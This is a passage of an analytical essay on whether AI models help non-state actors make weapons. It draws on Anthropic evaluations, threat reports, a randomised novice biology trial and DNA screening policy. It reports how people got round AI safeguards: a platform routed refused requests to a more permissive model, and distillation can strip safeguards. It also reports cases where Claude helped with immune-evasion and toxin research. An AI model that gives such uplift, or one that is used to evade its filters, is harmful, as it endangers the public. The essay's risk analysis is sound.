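Anthropic had no human results on the same photos, so for comparison it used figures from GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess where a street scene is. The top 0.01 percent of players had a median error of 151 km, but they saw different images and could move around within the scene. The comparison is good evidence that the best models are at least close to expert level, but not that they are exactly four times as accurate.

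Another test asked models to find where each of 1,697 people lived from a week of their old Twitter posts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did nearly as well as Mythos Preview, with a median error of 26 km compared with 20 km. At least one model placed 135 of the people, or 8 percent, within 1 km of their assessed home. Most of these people had revealed where they lived by naming a street, a venue or a university building.

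Models also had to decide which social media accounts belonged to the same person. AI had generated the accounts to resemble those of protest movement members in Mexico City and Kolkata. An analyst would need two and a half hours just to read a typical sample of about 37,000 words, while Mythos Preview produced a full assessment in about 11 minutes. For 1,000 such samples, reading alone would take an analyst 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. One copy of the model would need about 183 hours to assess them, and many copies could run at once.

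Anthropic argues that cost has protected many people from this kind of attention more than secrecy has. The clues were already public, but nobody would pay an analyst to put them together. If that cost falls, an armed group could look for critics, informers or officials without an intelligence service of its own. But the evaluations gave the models their material, whereas a small group would have to find its own and may have little beyond public posts. The tests also did not cover locating someone on a battlefield in real time.

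In the drone tests, each model worked alone to write software to steer a simulated quadcopter into a vehicle. After each launch, it saw the result and could revise its code. The tests covered nine settings of varying difficulty, with five trials of 12 launches in each, for a total of 540 launches per model.

| Model | Median error on photos | Photos placed within 1 km | Simulated drone launches that hit |
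|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% | 10% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 20% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% | 1.6% |

Hit rates varied widely between settings, which the averages don't show. Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80 percent of launches. This fell to 47 percent when the vehicle was moving at road speed, and to 8 percent when it was also hard to see. None of the models could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evasive or surrounded by decoys. Kimi K3 hit the parked vehicle on 15 percent of launches and hit almost nothing in the other settings.

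Kimi K3 did much better at an easier task, dropping an object from a drone onto a stationary target. On 83 percent of flights, its typical drop landed within five metres. This task is closer to what Mexico's cartels do with their quadcopters, although they have done it with human pilots and without a language model. On a third task, flying to a destination despite interference with satellite navigation, Kimi K3 ended up more than 100 metres away, and no model succeeded at the hardest setting. Against an army that can jam signals and hide its vehicles, software like this would therefore have been much less useful than its best scores suggest.

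### Why a score is not uplift

Anthropic states that it did not measure uplift directly. The scores are for models working alone, not for people using them. As an invented example, suppose a group's engineer can write software that hits a target 30 percent of the time, or 40 percent with a model's help. The uplift is ten percentage points, even if the model alone would have scored only 20 percent. If the engineer could have reached 40 percent with free software from the internet, there is no uplift. A group with no engineer might gain much more, if its members could get the software running on a real drone.

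Broekaert and Clarke point out that widely used open-source software already supports autonomous flight, and that other free projects can detect and track objects from the air. A fair test of what AI adds would compare a team using these tools with a team using the same tools and an AI model.

The scores could understate or overstate what the models can do in practice. Anthropic considers them a lower bound because the models had no internet access, no finished software to build on and no human partner to notice their mistakes. A motivated person would have all three. But the simulated world was much simpler than a real one, and simulated hardware doesn't break, overheat or arrive with a faulty part. Anthropic accepts that there is no substitute for tests with real hardware when engineering has to work on a battlefield.

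### Weapons programmes that used Claude

Real weapons developers have also used AI. Anthropic's threat report from the same month describes six groups or individuals who used Claude for work on conventional weapons, or for the purchasing and intelligence that support it.

| Where | Link to a state | What they used Claude for | How far they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Yemen | Not stated | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
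| Russia | Claimed state funding, which Anthropic could not confirm | Software for a drone swarm | Simulations, with code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| China | Probably a defence manufacturer | A specification and proposal for an anti-torpedo system | A proposal of more than 200 pages |
| China | Signs of a link to military research institutions | Software for jamming and suppressing air defences | Twelve versions of a suite with about 16 modules |
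| Russia | A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Finding suppliers and drafting purchase documents | Requests for quotes and tender documents |
| China | Wrote briefings for senior party, military or security leaders | Research on foreign directed-energy weapons | Briefings and a 23-page report |

None of these people were beginners. In the four cases that involved developing weapons, Anthropic found that the developers already had expertise in the hardware and access to it, and Claude saved them labour. The cases are therefore poor evidence that AI turns novices into weapons makers. In most of the six cases, the users also seem to have been working for a state or hoping to sell to one. That doesn't show that states use AI for weapons more than armed groups do, because Anthropic sees only its own users and chose its most notable cases.

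The Russian drone developers come closest to what Fishman has in mind. Anthropic thinks they were a small team of freelancers who did civilian and military work, not a state body. They set out to build software for a drone swarm that could choose targets and attack without a person's approval. A few years ago, that might have been a defence company's project. But the developers had ties to a university with a federal research centre, and Anthropic does not report that the swarm ever flew.

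The Yemeni cell had the most ambitious plans, including a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 km. It used Claude in place of human software engineers and ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that AI would replace scarce specialists in this way. Yet the cell still needed a rocket and somewhere to launch it. A field test appears to have failed, and within hours the cell's members were asking Claude why.

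AI may have helped at that point too, because a group that understands why a test failed needs fewer test rockets. But Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

Anthropic concludes from its evaluations that AI gives groups with few resources expertise they did not have, and helps states that are short of analysts and engineers. It expects many of these actors to remain "bottlenecked by material constraints", and calls for research into whether AI can also help them get around those constraints. The Moscow procurement manager was trying to do roughly that, using Claude to look for foreign suppliers and intermediaries for goods that Russia had trouble buying directly. But the manager had money and probably government customers, and Anthropic does not show that Claude helped the manager buy anything that would have been unavailable without it.

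Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to all six operations. The ban may not have stopped the Yemeni cell's software work, because the cell had already built simulation tools that run offline, without Claude.

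## Does AI help novices do dangerous biology?

The weapons developers who used Claude already knew how to build hardware. The greater worry is that cheap expertise could let people with no relevant training cause a disaster. This would matter most in biology, because a disease that spreads between people can do far more damage than it cost to make. If each case leads to two more, a single infection causes 1,024 new ones in the tenth round of transmission, at no extra cost to the attacker.

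Biologists publish much of what they know, and AI models have learned from it. The best models already outscore experts on some written tests about planning and troubleshooting experiments. But the work also requires a laboratory and practical skill, and Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed despite having millions of dollars and a trained virologist. Biology is therefore a good test of whether expert advice is enough, but researchers have to watch beginners try to follow that advice in a real laboratory to find out.

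### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The difference in performance between the groups therefore directly measures uplift.

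Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. The organisers told participants what to achieve, but participants had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They got safety training but no other teaching in the laboratory, and they could not ask anyone outside for help. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

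The study's five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used only harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
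|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | **7%** | **5%** | **0.79 (0.24 to 2.62)** |

A ratio above 1 means the AI group did better, and a ratio of 1 means AI had no effect. The confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Every interval in the table includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant.

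The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63 percent of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. But this comparison leaves out people who dropped out, and they may have differed between the groups, so the result is weaker than it looks. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 19 percent.

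AI also seems to have helped people get started. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for every step except the last step of assembling DNA. People who got further in eight weeks might have finished with more time, but the trial didn't test that.

### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

Far fewer novices finished than the researchers or forecasters had expected, with or without AI. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Experts and superforecasters in a companion survey predicted 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, which means they expected AI to more than double the success rate.

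The trial found no significant difference, but with only nine successes in total, it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect, by Hong and colleagues' calculation. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 percent, the chance would have been 73 percent.

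The trial is more informative about how well novices did in absolute terms than about how they compared with the internet group. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks. Allowing for chance, the success rate for similar people in the same conditions would probably be between 2 and 13 percent. So AI models from mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks.

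Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model to get a better estimate of the uplift. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at 86 percent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

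For the core tasks together, the model's estimate of the ratio of success rates with and without AI was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 1,000 similar novices attempted these tasks, about 66 would succeed without AI and about 87 with it, though the number with AI could plausibly be from 45 to 155. A modest ratio can add a noticeable number of capable people if many try, but most of those who succeed with AI would have succeeded without it.

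These figures apply to legal tasks in a laboratory that somebody else had built and stocked, so participants did not have to obtain materials, set up equipment or avoid the police. They also practised the steps separately rather than as one continuous project. Someone who finished every task might still have been unable to run a real project alone. But participants could not study outside the sessions, and a determined person could work longer hours for more than eight weeks. These conditions were the same for both groups, so they don't show whether the uplift would be larger or smaller outside the trial. That depends partly on how much AI helps with the work the trial left out.

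The participants were also not typical beginners. Both groups averaged about 115 on a test of non-verbal reasoning, where the average score is 100. People with higher scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells, while prior biology experience made no clear difference.

The trial used older models, which is the most obvious reason not to apply its result to today's. It began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and participants had only a couple of weeks with GPT-5. Anthropic has since said that Opus 4 was well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but the company no longer gives that assurance for its current models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

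### Why novices do better on a computer

AI seems to help novices much more with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

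The bottom of that range is slightly above 2.62, the top of the range for a typical laboratory task in the trial. The two studies measured different things, so comparing them is not a formal test, but the contrast is large enough to need an explanation.

Dangerous biology involves physical work, and a novice with correct answers may still fail to keep cells alive and free of contamination. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) distinguish uplift in practical skill from uplift in knowledge. Their small pilot study of people who had never worked in a biology laboratory had too few participants to give statistically significant results.

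Video may teach this kind of skill better than text. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. But a lack of tacit knowledge held participants back less than the researchers had expected. They had thought growing cells would be hard to learn without a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it.

The time available may also matter. An immediate answer helps a lot when someone has only a few hours to solve a problem, but someone with eight weeks may find the same answer on a website a few days later. In that case, a large advantage on a short test would become a head start in the laboratory. That would fit the result that people with AI saved six days in growing cells, though neither study tested this explanation directly.

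Part of the gap came from bad advice. Participants had to choose the right fragments and materials to assemble DNA, and the models often got these wrong. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was no quicker to request the correct ones. Because these errors came from a lack of knowledge rather than manual skill, better models could fix them without any change in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues note that AI tools made for biology have already reduced such errors.

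Novices also failed to get the best results from the models. Zhang found that AI models alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 percent never uploaded an image, even though a photo can show a problem that a beginner can't describe. Participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. The same model could be more useful to an expert, who is better able to question it and judge its answers.

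People's impressions are a poor guide to how much AI helps. Over the weeks, people using AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Anthropic's risk thresholds

AI companies cannot run an eight-week trial before every release, so they rely on quicker tests and expert judgement. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, is mainly about the novices Amodei worries about. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make, obtain and use a known type of weapon. A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can substitute for the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

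Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 still has several of the weaknesses that kept an earlier model below the higher threshold, which limit its ability to replace scarce human experts.

Anthropic applies the stricter safeguards when it can no longer rule the danger out. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, to develop such weapons. Anthropic's judgement on CB-1 doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, because it concerns newer models and is a precaution rather than a measurement of what novices have achieved.

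Anthropic was more definite about people with resources. In its June assessment, which *Claude Fable 5* reproduces, it concluded that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It put the model below CB-2 but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gave limited uplift to people who otherwise lacked the ability, but it was uncertain how much the model could speed up weapons development by those who already had expertise.

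In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one exercise, participants had 16 hours to produce a technical report with the model's help, and 13 of the 16 people in the biology scenario said they could not have finished by the deadline without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with Opus 5.5. But no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

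The participants' own estimates may be unreliable, given how people's impressions shifted in the laboratory trial. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but doubts that this way of testing would predict a sudden jump in ability.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the previous model, reaches a similar view. It accepts that the model was probably below CB-2, but criticises how much the decision depended on a few people's opinions. Some of the key tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also thought one automated test might have understated the model's ability, because the humans it was compared with had two to ten times as many resources. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks.

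It is also hard to use these judgements to measure progress. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the threshold for new weapons among the changes to the company's safety policy, so "below CB-2" may not have meant quite the same thing in June as it did in November.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the company's newest model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. If this works as intended, an unknown beginner gets less help with dangerous biology than an established laboratory does. Safeguards have not always worked well. In Zhang's study, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be relevant to misuse. Anthropic also warns that when another company trains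 a model on Claude's answers, the new model can gain dangerous abilities without the safeguards.

### Scientists who used Claude

Anthropic's September threat report also describes five cases in which people used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before. The people in all five cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Much of this research could lead to a vaccine or a medicine as well as a weapon.

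| Research | Link to a state | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Planned for a military research institute | Blocked the grant application, but later helped to edit research documents |
| How an animal virus adapts to mammals | Not stated | Helped with data analysis, study design and writing |
| How a family of viruses evades the immune system | A state-associated laboratory | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
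| A catalogue of natural toxins and software to improve on them | A state-supported programme | Helped to build both |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | A national research programme | Helped with the research and the progress reports |

Claude's help ranged from clerical work to substantial scientific assistance. Anthropic's filters confined the researcher working on the animal virus to two of the company's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks, but Anthropic judged the uplift limited. Opus 5, a much stronger model, supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan for the grant application on immune evasion. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

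The toxin research also went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, not to stop specialists from studying new molecules. The company concludes that it cannot reliably use filters to determine an expert's intent, and that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has checked.

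That gives a private company a lot of discretion over who may do which research. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, describes this as making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WDBO.

The scientists on the military-linked project used a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The developers also set up the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to another company's more permissive model.

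None of these cases shows AI turning a beginner into a capable biologist. The scientists already had training, and several had laboratories and public funding. AI mostly saved them time, as it did for the participants in the Mythos 5.2 exercise. At least four of the five projects had some connection to a state, so any productivity they gained from Claude mainly benefited states, which already had the equipment.

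But we can't tell from these cases how many novices have tried. Like the hacking and weapons cases, they were selected because they were notable. A beginner who asks an openly dangerous question and is refused also leaves much less to investigate than a scientist who works with Claude for weeks. Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because that search targeted institutions, it would not have found a person working alone.

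The evidence so far suggests that AI does more to strengthen trained people than to make novices capable, but the evidence on the two groups is not equally strong. Novices were studied in a randomised trial, though with old models. The evidence on scientists covers newer models but consists of selected cases with no comparison group. A trial that gave novices and trained biologists the same harmless tasks, with and without a current model, would show which group gains more.

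States can also hide a weapons project inside a large research system with real laboratories and a plausible civilian purpose, an advantage that better advice would not give a small group. Anthropic notes that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

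## Will equipment and materials remain a limit?

The simple cost model assumed that AI makes expertise cheaper and leaves other prices alone. But good advice can also reduce how much equipment and material a project needs. If *k* is the fraction of the other spending that remains, the new cost becomes:

(1 − *s*) × *k* + *s*/*f*

If expertise makes up 20 percent of a project's cost, making it ten times cheaper cuts the total only to 82 percent of the original. Also halving spending on equipment and materials cuts it to 42 percent. Savings on capital therefore matter most for outcomes that depend mainly on capital.

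An actor short of capital could rent equipment, make do with ordinary hardware, waste less on failed attempts, raise more money, or look for a cheaper way to reach the same goal. AI might help with all five, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Renting a laboratory

Renting equipment can be much cheaper than buying it. A group that needs a $500,000 machine for only ten days would pay $10,000 to rent it at $1,000 a day, a fiftieth of the purchase price. Hackers already save money this way by renting computers by the hour.

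Chemists and biologists can do something similar with a cloud laboratory, where robots carry out experiments that customers specify over the internet. Customers don't do the lab work themselves, so the laboratory also supplies some of the tacit knowledge that beginners lack. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to automated equipment to build Coscientist, which planned and ran some standard chemical reactions. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced a much larger experiment in February 2026. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reactions for making a protein outside living cells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them. The cost of making the protein fell by 40 percent.

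The laboratory's owner was a partner in the Ginkgo experiment, and its staff still prepared and loaded the materials, so the experiment doesn't show what a stranger could get a cloud laboratory to do. Robots also work best on procedures that someone has already standardised, and they can't make cells grow faster.

Renting also lets somebody else see the work. A cloud laboratory's computers record who ordered each step, and its operator can check customers and turn them away. These checks are largely up to the operators. The US government's November 2026 screening policy covers purchases of synthetic DNA and the machines that make it, but not laboratory time. An operator who sees only one part of a project may fail to recognise its purpose.

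Rented services can still be easier to supervise than privately owned machines. In the 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested having a few closely monitored providers make DNA as a service, rather than letting anyone buy a machine to make it at home.

### Ordinary hardware and Project Fetch

Mexico's cartels showed that a cheap commercial product can sometimes do a job that once required military equipment. AI could make this more common if it helps untrained people control hardware they have never used. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a small experiment on whether it can.

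In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers into two teams of four. None had much experience with robots. Each team had a day to get a commercially available four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, but only one team could use Claude. The teams started with the manufacturer's controller, then had to connect their own computers to the robot and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself.

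The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed incorrect information it found online, gave up on the easiest method and had still not connected by lunch. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, so the true gap may have been larger.

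The team without Claude was faster at some tasks, such as writing a program to steer the robot, though its program was harder to use. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

Two teams are too few for a reliable estimate of uplift. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have disoriented them more than it would other people. Anthropic expects the gap to be smaller among people less familiar with AI.

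In a follow-up, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, do most of the same tasks alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the times were:

| Who did the work | Total time for the four tasks |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
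| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | Just under 10 minutes |

The model was almost 19 times as fast as the team with Claude, less than a year after that team had needed a person for every step. But it couldn't fetch the ball either. It could get the robot behind the ball but controlled the pushes badly. People using the handheld controller had learned to control the pushes with some practice, because they could see the ball drift and correct their next move.

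The experiments are good evidence that AI makes an existing machine easier to use, but much weaker evidence that ordinary machines can replace specialised ones. AI did not make the robot cheaper, and the robot could still do only what its manufacturer had built it to do. Anthropic itself notes that designing and building new hardware is a different problem from controlling existing hardware. Some equipment is also specialised for physical reasons that software cannot change, such as the equipment needed to produce plutonium.

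### Fewer failed attempts

If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, a project needs ten attempts on average to succeed once. If better advice raises the chance to 20 percent, it needs five, which halves the average spending on materials for those attempts. The improvement can matter even more when materials are scarce. If a project has enough for only three attempts, the better advice raises its chance of at least one success from 27 percent to 49 percent.

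Novices have already saved some attempts by using AI. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, people with AI typically needed three attempts to grow cells instead of four, which saved 25 percent of the materials if every attempt used the same amount. In the robot experiment, much of Opus 4.7's code worked the first time, which neither human team had managed. But a failed program wastes almost no materials, unlike a failed rocket test, which uses up the rocket.

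AI can't remove the need for physical tests, because some failures come from facts that nobody thought to include in the calculation. The team with Claude trained its robot to recognise a green ball, but this stopped working well when the ball was on green artificial grass. A much more serious example is Castle Bravo, an American test of a thermonuclear bomb in 1954. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recounts that the designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. They had wrongly assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. Radioactive fallout reached nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

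These weapons designers were among the best in the world, and they had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. A better model of the physics might have revealed the mistake, but they would have needed a reason to doubt the assumption. A small group that relies on simulation has the same problem and fewer chances to discover its mistakes before they matter.

### More money, or a cheaper method

Money is the most general substitute for missing equipment, and groups can raise it through AI-assisted crime. The extortionists in Anthropic's September report sought up to $2.5 million for one victim's data. That sum would buy a great deal of computing or many commercial drones.

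A ransom of $2.5 million would not go far towards a nuclear programme. The plutonium plants that the Livermore laboratory priced at $60 million in the 1960s would cost roughly $600 million today, or 240 such ransoms. A group would also have to spend the money without revealing its source or purpose. More money does not solve the problem that kept Aum Shinrikyo away from legitimate suppliers, and larger purchases may attract more attention.

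A group that can't get the equipment or materials for one method may find it easier to look for another. For example, a group that wants to close a factory can hack its computers instead of bombing the building. Navies did much the same when they used submarines to counter aircraft carriers. An AI adviser that knows many fields could suggest substitutes that a specialist in one field would miss.

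A substitute usually does only part of what the original would, as the cartels' quadcopters show. That may be enough for a group that only wants to cause damage, but not for one that wants to govern territory.

It is harder to say how cheap a method could become, because today's prices reflect the methods people know about, which are not necessarily the cheapest possible. The physicist Michael Nielsen illustrates this in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) with the energy in a nuclear explosion. One kiloton of explosive energy equals a little over a million kilowatt-hours, which would cost on the order of $50,000 as electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nuclear weapons are expensive mainly because the known ways of releasing that energy need fissile material, and nobody has found an easy way to produce it.

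### Could there be a cheap route to mass harm?

In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks readers to imagine that Szilard had also discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Bostrom calls this scenario "easy nukes".

Szilard could have tried to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists would eventually have made it too. Governments could have banned nuclear physics, but scientists abroad would have continued, and the ban would have made people curious. Governments could also have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries. Bostrom expects many cities would still have been destroyed, because a few of the millions of people able to destroy one would have wanted to.

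The scenario illustrates Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation, Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

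Of the kinds of vulnerability in Bostrom's paper, "easy nukes" are the most relevant to non-state actors. The danger depends on how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, but if the same team could make a sufficiently deadly disease, a single success could kill billions.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) describes a similar idea, which he calls "recipes for ruin". These are simple, immensely destructive methods that are easy to carry out and almost impossible to control. He writes that we don't yet know of any, but he worries that very advanced AI could speed up science enough to find one that people would otherwise have taken centuries to discover, or missed altogether.

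Aum Shinrikyo's failures and the price of plutonium show that certain known methods are hard, but they provide little evidence about whether someone could find easier ones. Expert intuition isn't a reliable guide either. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

Nielsen thinks chance has explored only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of matter, so he doesn't accept the argument that someone would have stumbled on a simple recipe by now if one existed. A person who understands the science can search much more efficiently. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once they understood enough chemistry, they could start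 a fire that spread across the planet.

The example shows only that such a world is possible. We would need evidence about our own physics or biology to show that we live in one. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

When Bostrom first released the paper in 2018, the economist Robin Hanson wrote in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that he had yet to see data showing that individuals and small groups were becoming more destructive over time. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had looked at the lethality of weapons and found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. This is a good reply to the claim that the danger has been rising steadily, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because in the easy nukes scenario there would have been no trend before the discovery.

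A failed search is some evidence that no recipe exists, and a more thorough search gives stronger evidence. Suppose the initial probability that a recipe exists is 10 percent. If a search with a 20 percent chance of finding an existing recipe turns up nothing, the probability falls to about 8 percent. If the search had a 90 percent chance, it falls to about 1 percent. So far, scientists have mostly been looking for other things, and deliberately searching for a recipe to settle the question would be dangerous.

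If such a route existed, states would lose much of their advantage in causing damage. Yet Bostrom's main remedies would make governments more powerful. He argues that only far more effective policing and global governance could protect the world from every vulnerability of this kind, and that the policing might require constant surveillance of everyone. He says little about the drawbacks. Hanson objected that anyone looking for new benefits of stronger government should also look for new dangers.

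### Screening orders and customers

Even without a recipe for ruin, governments will have to rely more on controlling materials, equipment and services if cheaper expertise means that a lack of skill stops fewer people. Such controls have partly worked for nuclear weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nuclear controls were enforceable, at great cost, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

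Synthetic DNA is the closest equivalent in biology. Researchers can order it from a company or print it on a benchtop synthesizer, a machine small enough for an ordinary laboratory. Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. They also verify the customer's identity and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

Chemists first made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. According to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and companies used it voluntarily. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy with penalties behind it. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington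 nonprofit, sets out the main rules:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA.
- They must report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

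The rules take full effect in October 2027. A researcher who breaks them can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, which leaves out many of the people it is meant to stop. Some suppliers may screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage by the journal *Science*, describes other gaps. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, said that the 50-unit threshold leaves short pieces unscreened. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that many benchtop machines are already in use, that the policy applies only in the United States, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it from scratch. The agency responsible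 for the technical standards may not get enough money to do the work.

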